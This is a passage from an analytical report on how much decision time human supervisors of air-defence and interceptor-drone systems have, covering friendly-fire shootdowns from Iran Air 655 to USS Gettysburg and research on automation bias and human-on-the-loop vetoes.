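The closest call made public was on 30 January 2024. According to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. A defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that the missile came that close and that the ship used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence. According to Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024), Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres per hour, so this one was about 6 seconds from impact. American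 destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, CNN reported in a passage quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At eight miles, the same missile would have been 42 seconds away.

The missile was alone and subsonic, so neither speed nor numbers can explain why the Gravely shot it down so late. If the ship's radar had detected it at 29.8 kilometres, about 90 seconds would have passed before the gun stopped it. The radar may have detected it much later, an earlier shot may have missed, or the crew may have hesitated. The official declined to say why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons.

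In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly jets and shot one down. The first sign of trouble reached the carrier group at 11:25 p.m., followed by a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order the crew to stop firing for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The identification equipment had been faulty for weeks, and the data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. More time before the shot would have helped only if the crew had used it to get better information.

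### What shortens the window most

The table compares the causes, starting from the supersonic missile that leaves about 19 seconds. Each row changes one thing about that case and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Left for the decision | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 s | |
| The radar detects the missile at 18.5 km | 6.1 s | 12.6 s |
| The missile flies at 1,200 m/s | 11.0 s | 7.7 s |
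| The only reviewer first spends 15 s on another missile | 3.7 s | 15.0 s |
| The crew spends 10 s asking another ship for approval | 8.7 s | 10.0 s |
| The officer takes 0.22 s to press the button | 18.5 s | 0.2 s |

Late detection is often the most serious problem because it leaves less time for every later step. In the National Research Council's model, cutting a missile's radar cross-section to one-hundredth reduced the maximum interception distance from at least 55 nautical miles to 22 for a Mach 4 missile and 6 for a Mach 8 missile. The council judged a small cross-section more important to a missile's survival than an increase in speed from Mach 6.5 to Mach 8. The defender can compensate with a more powerful radar, but Boord and Hoffman point out that doubling the detection distance takes 16 times the power.

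Slow approval is the easiest delay for commanders to change, because it depends on who has to agree and how they communicate. Ousborne argued for setting rules in advance so that operators would not have to work out a response during the attack. Such rules can save the 10 seconds spent asking another ship, but the crew still has to determine whether a particular radar track is a missile or a returning jet.

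The racing pilots took 0.22 seconds to react when steering, and pressing a button after making a decision should take about as long. That is about 1 per cent of the 19-second window and 2 per cent of the 9 seconds that the captains gave as their minimum. Reflexes matter more at very short range. If a drone flying at 40 metres per second comes round a building 60 metres from a soldier, it will arrive in 1.5 seconds, and a 0.22-second reaction takes up 15 per cent of that. Even then, seeing the drone 10 metres farther away would gain more time than eliminating the human delay.

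## Air defence in automatic mode and its mistaken shootdowns

The Phalanx gun that USS Gravely fired in January 2024 can operate automatically, as can the larger missile systems Aegis and Patriot. Their crews decide beforehand how much of the engagement loop to automate, and they can change the setting during an attack. In four of five mistaken shootdowns between 1988 and 2024, a person decided to fire at an aircraft that they or their equipment had misidentified. The other came from a launch that nobody had ordered.

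### Phalanx

The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed gun system of its kind that searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself. A sailor chooses the mode at a control panel. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the sailor presses the button. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria, unless the sailor overrides it.

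The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn enough to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. These criteria are all about motion, and Phalanx does not query the object's transponder, so a friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship could meet them all. The crew has to protect such a jet by keeping it away from the ship or keeping the gun out of automatic mode.

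The override works only if the sailor uses it early. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so about 16 rounds leave the barrel during a 0.22-second reaction, and noticing that the target is wrong takes longer than that.

A Phalanx gun also fired at the wrong target during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its gun in automatic mode near the battleship USS Missouri when an Iraqi missile approached. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that produces false radar echoes. According to the Pentagon's report on depleted uranium in that war, Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri.

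### Aegis

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, a fact sheet last updated in 2021, says the radar can track more than 100 targets. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, the computers merge data from several sensors into one track. Operators then select a weapon, and the computers work out when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

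How much the operators still do depends on doctrine, the Navy's term for rules that the crew enters into the computer. Crews use these rules to select and adjust the system's automated reactions to threats, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals. The specification covers naval combat systems in general and distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

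A rule might cover any track that is within 20 kilometres, flying below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second, heading for the ship and giving no reply that identifies it as friendly. (The numbers are invented.) The crew can set the system to respond to such a track with an alert, a recommendation to fire or a launch. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons policy, describes an Aegis mode called Auto-Special, a form of pre-authorisation in which the ship launches at tracks that fit the rules without anyone approving each shot. The crew can stop all launches with a single switch that blocks the firing circuit.

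### Patriot

Patriot is a truck-mounted missile system that defends bases and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Before an attack, its operators load the codes for identification friend or foe (IFF), mark the corridors that friendly aircraft will use, and set the criteria the software uses to classify radar tracks as aircraft or different kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a target and an operator has to order the launch. In automatic mode, the software launches unless an operator stops it. Crews have mostly used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to react.

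Operators can block a single engagement or put the launchers in standby, which prevents them from firing. American forces also have two standard orders for stopping fire. Under "cease fire", crews launch no new missiles but let those already in the air continue to their targets. Under "hold fire", they must also destroy the missiles in the air if they can. A crew that realises its mistake after launch therefore needs a "hold fire" order before the missile reaches its target.

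### Interceptor drones that wait for a person

Several Ukrainian interceptor drones do nearly everything automatically but still need one human command. The Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If one person spent 15 seconds approving each of the 64 attacks, the approvals would take 16 minutes. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Kokhanovskyy wants them changed.

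Another interceptor, LITAVR, gives its operator more time. Цензор.НЕТ's *В Україні показали перший в світі комплекс ППО з автономним дроном* describes a field test by LITAVR's maker, F-Drones. The operator presses "Start", and the drone takes off, flies to the target and locks on. A few hundred metres away, it slows down and follows the target, and it attacks only if the operator presses "Intercept".

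If a target flies at 50 metres per second and the operator takes 30 seconds to decide, the target gets 1.5 kilometres closer to whatever it is attacking, but an interceptor following it stays within reach. An earlier version of LITAVR had a top speed of 350 kilometres per hour (97 metres per second), according to 24 Канал's *Без пилота от взлета до перехвата*, so it could close a 300-metre gap to this target in about 6 seconds. If the interceptor sends back pictures as it follows, the operator can also look at the target from much closer than anyone on the ground.

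This works only when the interceptor is faster than its target. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones have cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. LITAVR's new version is also unproven in combat. Its maker calls it the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, but 24 Канал notes that nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

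*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system in which the human command comes earlier than in LITAVR. The operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the drone then flies out, identifies the enemy drone, tracks it and strikes it by itself. The ministry says the technology automates 95 per cent of the interception cycle and has passed tests in combat conditions near Kharkiv. Both designs would usually be described as having a human in the loop, but LITAVR's operator gives the final command when the interceptor is close to the target, while the operator of the ministry's system gives it before the interceptor has identified the target.

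### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the roughly seven-minute flight from the ship's recorded data.

| Iranian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also use |
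| About 10:20 | The captain of Vincennes learns that the aircraft may be a threat |
| 10:24:22 | The ship launches two missiles |
| 10:24:43 | The missiles hit the airliner |

The captain authorised the launch by turning a key while also fighting Iranian gunboats, so Aegis did not fire automatically. Crew members had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the ship's data showed an aircraft climbing and flying at about 380 knots. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

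The mistake probably began with a transponder code. A sailor queried the aircraft soon after take-off and got a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. His equipment was still set to the area around the airport, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and another sailor looked for it in the airline timetable without finding it. An officer said that the aircraft might be civilian, and the captain acknowledged him. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive.

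The ship's displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens showed where the aircraft was, but its altitude appeared only as a number on a small separate display. To see that it was climbing, someone had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Later analysts have suggested that a reused track number was another cause. The computers had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft descending far away, so a sailor who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

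According to the inquiry, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. This is nearly 12 times the 19 seconds that a supersonic sea-skimming missile would leave, although he also had to deal with the gunboats in that time. When he fired, the airliner was about 10 nautical miles away and would have taken another 95 seconds to reach the ship. Waiting would have helped only if someone had used the time to recheck the altitude, which could have been done earlier. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had been watching the same aircraft and had judged it harmless.

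### Two Patriot shootdowns, March and April 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the way the jet was descending had led Patriot's software to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many kinds of missile found around the world and were broader than the threat from Iraq required.

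Several other checks failed. The battery had not loaded all the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct data link to the wider air picture. The crew followed its rules when it ordered the launch. The inquiry noted that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

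The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a few more seconds would probably have prevented this shootdown, even if nobody had questioned the software's classification.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command found that the system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the launchers were at first in standby and could not fire. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the software was in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready.

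The track was false, probably because of interference between Patriot radars close together. More time would probably have helped here too, because further radar sweeps might have shown that the track was false, and neighbouring batteries could have checked whether they also detected a missile. But this would have helped only if the launchers had stayed in standby. The officer had unintentionally turned a human-in-the-loop arrangement into a human-on-the-loop one.

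### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 8 January 2020

Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq that night and expected retaliation. Shortly after 6 a.m., a Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, and a short-range Tor missile unit shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed a chain of errors, including the unit's failure to realign its radar properly after moving. The directions on its display were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city.

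The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. According to the investigators, the rules required him to hold fire unless he received approval. He fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and again about half a minute later. Three days after the shootdown, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had only ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline shows more than four times as long between detection and the first shot.

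The misaligned radar explains only the error in direction. It could not have caused errors in the airliner's height or speed. The airliner was climbing, was more than 4,000 feet above the airport, and was flying at about 275 knots, while a cruise missile attacking the city would normally fly much lower and faster. With more time, the operator might have noticed this or got an answer from the centre, especially since the aircraft was flying away from him. But he had also broken a rule that would have protected the airliner when communications failed. The evidence comes mainly from Iran, which was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada and Ukraine criticised the inquiry as incomplete.

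### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, fired at two American jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis had attacked the carrier group with missiles and drones earlier that night, sooner than the crew had expected.

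The faults in the identification equipment would have mattered less if the sailors on duty had known that the IFF system was not working. The data link had been unreliable for weeks, but it came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots, according to Marine Corps Times. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the equipment worked, along with distractions.

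Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes.

A person again made the decision. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness, but still judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that officials called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat.

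The first sign of trouble came when a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the group had wrongly identified a cruise missile. The ship launched its second missile within about a minute of the first, so an order to hold fire would have had to arrive in that time to prevent the second launch. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet, but did not fire at it.

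Neither news account says how long the captain had before the first shot. More time might have let him ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air and see the jets slowing down to land, which a missile would not do. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

Friendly fire brought down American jets again in 2026, during the campaign against Iran. *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident* (Schogol) reports US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that congressional researchers also list them as friendly-fire losses. All six crew members survived. Central Command said it was investigating the cause. Without an official explanation, it is unclear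 whether the mistake lay with people, identification equipment or automatic fire.

### Machine errors and human errors

In most of the five earlier cases, faulty equipment produced a wrong identification that matched what the crew already expected, so it is hard to classify these cases as either human or machine mistakes.

| Shootdown | Who or what launched | What the equipment got wrong | What people got wrong |
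|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The captain | Nothing in the recorded track, but the display did not show the climb clearly | Expected an F-14 and misreported its altitude |
| Tornado | The crew, on the software's classification | Classified a jet as a missile; IFF failed | Trusted the classification |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Software, after an order to ready the launchers | Showed a missile that did not exist | Overlooked what "ready" meant in automatic mode |
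| Flight 752 | The operator | Showed the wrong direction, because the crew had misaligned the radar | Expected an attack and fired without approval |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | The captain | IFF and data link were unreliable | Believed that the equipment worked and that all friendly aircraft had landed |

Four of these shootdowns happened even though a person was in the loop. The crew that hit the Tornado had almost no other information to check the software's classification against. The captain of the Vincennes had accurate data but listened to colleagues who were wrong. Requiring human approval catches errors only if the person can check the target against information other than the report they were given, and has the time and a reason to do so.

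Automatic fire would not clearly have done better. On Vincennes, a rule that required a descending, accelerating target would have spared the airliner if it had used the recorded track. On Gettysburg, a rule that relied on IFF replies might have led the ship to fire at both jets, because the replies were unreliable. The inquiries also leave out most cases in which a person correctly refused to shoot, because such cases are rarely investigated. The captain of USS Sides is a rare recorded example.

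### The record of successful interceptions

More is publicly known about how often air defences succeed overall than about how often they succeed in automatic mode. The Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Marine Corps Times. There is no public record of any of these attacks hitting an American warship. But the Navy has not published how many interceptions used automatic mode, and officials have not said which mode Gravely's Phalanx was in.

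Tests fill only part of the gap. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that in 2017 the Navy demonstrated Aegis against a stream of supersonic sea-skimming targets, the kind of attack that leaves the least time for a person to approve firing. A further test planned for that September did not succeed because a target failed and the ship's own system had a fault.

In February 2026, a Ukrainian air force commander said Ukraine's interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the aerial targets destroyed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts their mission success rate above 60 per cent. Human pilots probably achieved most of this. The manufacturer SkyFall counts only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November among thousands of interceptions, DroneXL (2026) reports. In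 the assisted strike DroneXL describes, the software spotted the target long before the pilot could have, and flew the last part of the attack after the pilot let go of the controls.

Patriot's record in the 2003 campaign is the most useful because it includes both successes and mistakes. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight definite successes and one probable one. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft during the campaign, in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

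If the ninth interception succeeded, Patriot destroyed nine enemy missiles and two allied jets, so 18 per cent of the objects it destroyed were friendly. The share was this high despite a very low error rate per flight because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,500 to one. At half that error rate, Patriot would still have destroyed about one friendly aircraft for every nine missiles.

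The task force traced the mistakes to poor IFF performance, a lack of shared information about the airspace, and operating methods that relied too heavily on automation. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's nine missiles were spread over about a month. The task force therefore recommended giving operators more control. This would have weakened the defence little, because operators rarely faced more than one missile at a time.

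## How short decision windows affect the people supervising

Giving Patriot's operators more control, as the task force recommended, helps only if they can use it, which depends partly on what they were doing in the minutes before the decision. As machines have become faster, people have gone from flying aircraft and aiming weapons to watching software do both, and in some systems they can only stop a shot. People in these jobs tend to become less attentive and know less about the situation, and they need time before they can intervene.

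### From pilot to holder of a veto

A pilot learns about a target while steering towards it, whereas a supervisor knows only what the displays show. A supervisor with a veto may be busy with another task when an alert appears, and then has a few seconds to object.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes five levels of automation that the researchers Endsley and Kiris distinguished in 1995. At the first level, the person decides and acts alone. At the second, the system makes suggestions. At the third, the system decides but acts only if the person agrees, so the human is in the loop. At the fourth, the system acts unless the person vetoes it, so the human is on the loop. At the fifth, the person does nothing.

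Attention fades quickly when there is little to do. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Supervising a reliable weapon is a similar job, because mistakes that need a veto are rare.

Keeping part of the task seems to help people stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This is a performance argument for leaving weapon release to the pilot, separate from any ethical one.

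Endsley and Kiris studied situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris linked it to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People lost less awareness when they kept more control.

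Pooled results from 18 experiments on different degrees of automation show a similar pattern. With more automation, performance was better in normal conditions (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match) but worse when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Situation awareness also declined (−0.29), though this barely reached statistical significance. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the crew at the ammunition depot, that is the step from software that labels a track "probably a drone" to software that recommends firing at it.

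Results vary a good deal between experiments. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. They recovered worse from failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them, but had higher situation awareness when it chose between the options. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. Their doubt also applies to air defence, where a supervisor usually has to stop the machine rather than take over its work. The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris found therefore matter more here than any loss of manual skill.

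### What people do when the machine disagrees

Even an attentive supervisor may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested the first form of this bias in a simulated drone mission, with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online.

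In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's responses were random.

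When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online, but they almost never did so when it agreed. These figures cover both right and wrong first answers. In the rounds with disagreement, final accuracy was 54 per cent in the laboratory and 41 per cent online, compared with 72 and 65 per cent for first answers overall. Making the robot more human-like had little effect, since people reversed their answers 65 per cent of the time even for a machine that only displayed text.

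The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. In the laboratory, those who gave way had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before hearing the robot's opinion, while those who held firm had rated theirs at 66. The online group also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. But participants could take as long as they liked over each answer, so people can trust a machine too much even without time pressure.

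For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

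People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and were about 3 percentage points more likely to do so in the harder rounds. That difference does not isolate the effect of time, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they did only slightly better than guessing. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

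Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust the machine more without making them better at judging when it is wrong. However, the survey compared different people and did not train anyone.

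### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who were given the same task, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. For the rounds where the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

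The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as a possible explanation, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, though the statistical model adjusts for this. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. And they were students answering a survey rather than responding to a real missile attack.

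A second result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, is probably an artefact of how rounds were counted. Each cadet had five easier rounds, each with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice. Across all cadets, that makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. Their total therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's own answer, so there was nothing to change.

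### Does time pressure make it worse?

None of these experiments gave people different amounts of time for an otherwise identical decision, which a test of time pressure would need. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on decision aids that automation bias can get worse when time is short, because people stop looking for information that contradicts the computer. Her paper drew mainly on earlier work in aviation. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

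In a 2026 policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, concluding that under realistic conditions a human on the loop becomes a rubber stamp. It cites Cummings for the claim that automation bias intensifies as decision time shrinks. One of its examples is the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the crew's time at about a minute, so lack of time explains less of that case than ARI suggests.

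There is also a simple reason why a hurried person should often give way. Suppose the machine identifies 95 per cent of objects correctly, a person making a hasty check gets 80 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

Someone who always overruled the machine when they disagreed would be wrong five times out of six. If more time raised the person's accuracy to 99 per cent, the machine would be right in only 16 per cent of disagreements, and the person's decision should usually stand. A few more seconds can therefore change which of them is more likely to be right, provided the person can use the time to learn something new.

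Even the hasty check has some value. If the supervisor disagrees with the machine, there is a 17 per cent chance that the machine is wrong, which is reason enough to hold fire when the object might be an airliner. A supervisor who considers only which answer is more likely will shoot, because the machine is still more likely to be right.

### One person and many drones

Supervising several drones divides the person's attention further. Robotics researchers estimate how many one person can handle from two quantities: the time T a drone can work alone before it needs attention, and the time s it then takes up. The number is

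N = 1 + T / s

If each drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five. But the person has to remember or work out what each drone was doing before making a decision about it. If that takes another 10 seconds, each drone needs 25 seconds of attention and one person can supervise only three.

Better autopilots increase T, so the formula allows each person to supervise more drones. With 300 seconds of independent flight and 15 seconds of attention, it allows 21. But each drone then gets less than 5 per cent of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor knows less about what it has detected. The formula also assumes that drones need attention one at a time. If several find a possible target together, they form a queue like the one for the reviewers of incoming drones.

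People can manage many more robots by commanding them in groups. In OFFSET, a DARPA programme, one person supervised more than 100 small air and ground robots in a mock town by giving the swarm tactics to carry out instead of steering each robot. Researchers at Oregon State University estimated that the commander's workload often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. Group commands work for searching a street, but approving attacks one at a time takes as long for a robot in a swarm as for any other. A commander who approved attacks as a group would no longer be judging each target.

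### How approval becomes a formality

Supervisors have little reason to check a reliable machine. If it is right 99 times in 100, a supervisor who approves everything without looking will be too. A more careful supervisor would catch some of the remaining errors but get through fewer targets. Commanders who count targets will see the difference in speed every day, but the difference in accuracy only rarely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

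A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who was "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would be exercising little, if any, judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation was arguing that a manual control does not guarantee judgement, and that designers can also build human judgement into an automated system.

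The best-known allegation of such approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds approving each target marked by a program called Lavender. Unnamed officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If so, it could reveal that a suspect's wife was now using his phone, but not that his brother was.

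The Israeli military denied the account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. There is no public log of review times, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation by anonymous witnesses.

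If the figure is right, the hurry had a different cause from the hurry on a destroyer. The captains in the Red Sea had 9 to 20 seconds because a missile was on its way, and no superior could have given them more. A suspected fighter at home may move before the strike, but the attacker usually has minutes or hours.

The time pressure in Gaza would have come from the number of targets and from orders. +972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 6,170 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days for thirty analysts. Commanders could have provided that time by assigning more analysts or approving fewer strikes.

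Staff cuts can create the same pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps used the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find and identify targets. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for more than 100 times as many. The software may do most of the extra work well, but each person has far less time to check that work.

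### Adding up the time for a veto

Armed forces often present a human on the loop as a safeguard. To stop a mistaken shot, the supervisor has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and act before the weapon fires. ARI reports that people need about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about 7 seconds. These figures come mainly from a driving study in which people watched clips of simulated traffic and then reconstructed where the cars were, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly someone can understand a radar screen. The other times in the table are assumptions.

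| Step | Supervisor watching the display | Supervisor busy with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 1 s | 4 s |
| Understand the situation | 7 s | 7 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 2 s |
| Press the control, and the machine stops | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 11 s | 14 s |

Against the supersonic missile that left a ship's crew 19 seconds, either supervisor could stop the shot in time only if the machine waited until the last moment to fire. If it fired as soon as it had a firing solution, the supervisor might have a second or less to veto the shot. But waiting gives up the chance of a second shot. To keep that chance, the ship had to launch within 4 seconds, and even an attentive supervisor needs 7, including 3 to understand the situation. With the subsonic missile, the window was 58 seconds even when allowing for three shots, so a veto would be practical.

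ARI proposes that American law should require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for time-critical defence, and calls this a bare minimum. By the sum above, noticing, deciding and acting would take 4 of those seconds and leave 1 for understanding, less than ARI's own minimum of 3. Five seconds might be enough for someone already following the target, but not for someone interrupted by the alert.

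Even 19 seconds may not help if the supervisor, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, has almost nothing to check the classification against. A working veto therefore needs a separate source, such as a camera, a radio call or a neighbouring radar, that the supervisor can check within the window. The supervisor also needs permission to use the veto. An officer who faces punishment for letting a missile through, but not for failing to stop a mistaken shot, has a strong reason not to use it.

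A "hold fire" order can extend the veto beyond launch, but only for missiles that the crew can destroy in flight.

### What training and better displays can do

Defenders of supervised weapons can fairly reply that these experiments mostly used amateurs. A radar operator with years of practice recognises patterns that a survey participant has to work out, so the operator needs less than the 7 seconds for understanding. The West Point results fit this argument, although the cadets had no such experience. Displays can also help. On USS Vincennes, a screen that showed the airliner's climb directly might have exposed the mistake.

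One remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. This may help but is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants and those in the nine-country survey all answered first, and many still changed their minds.

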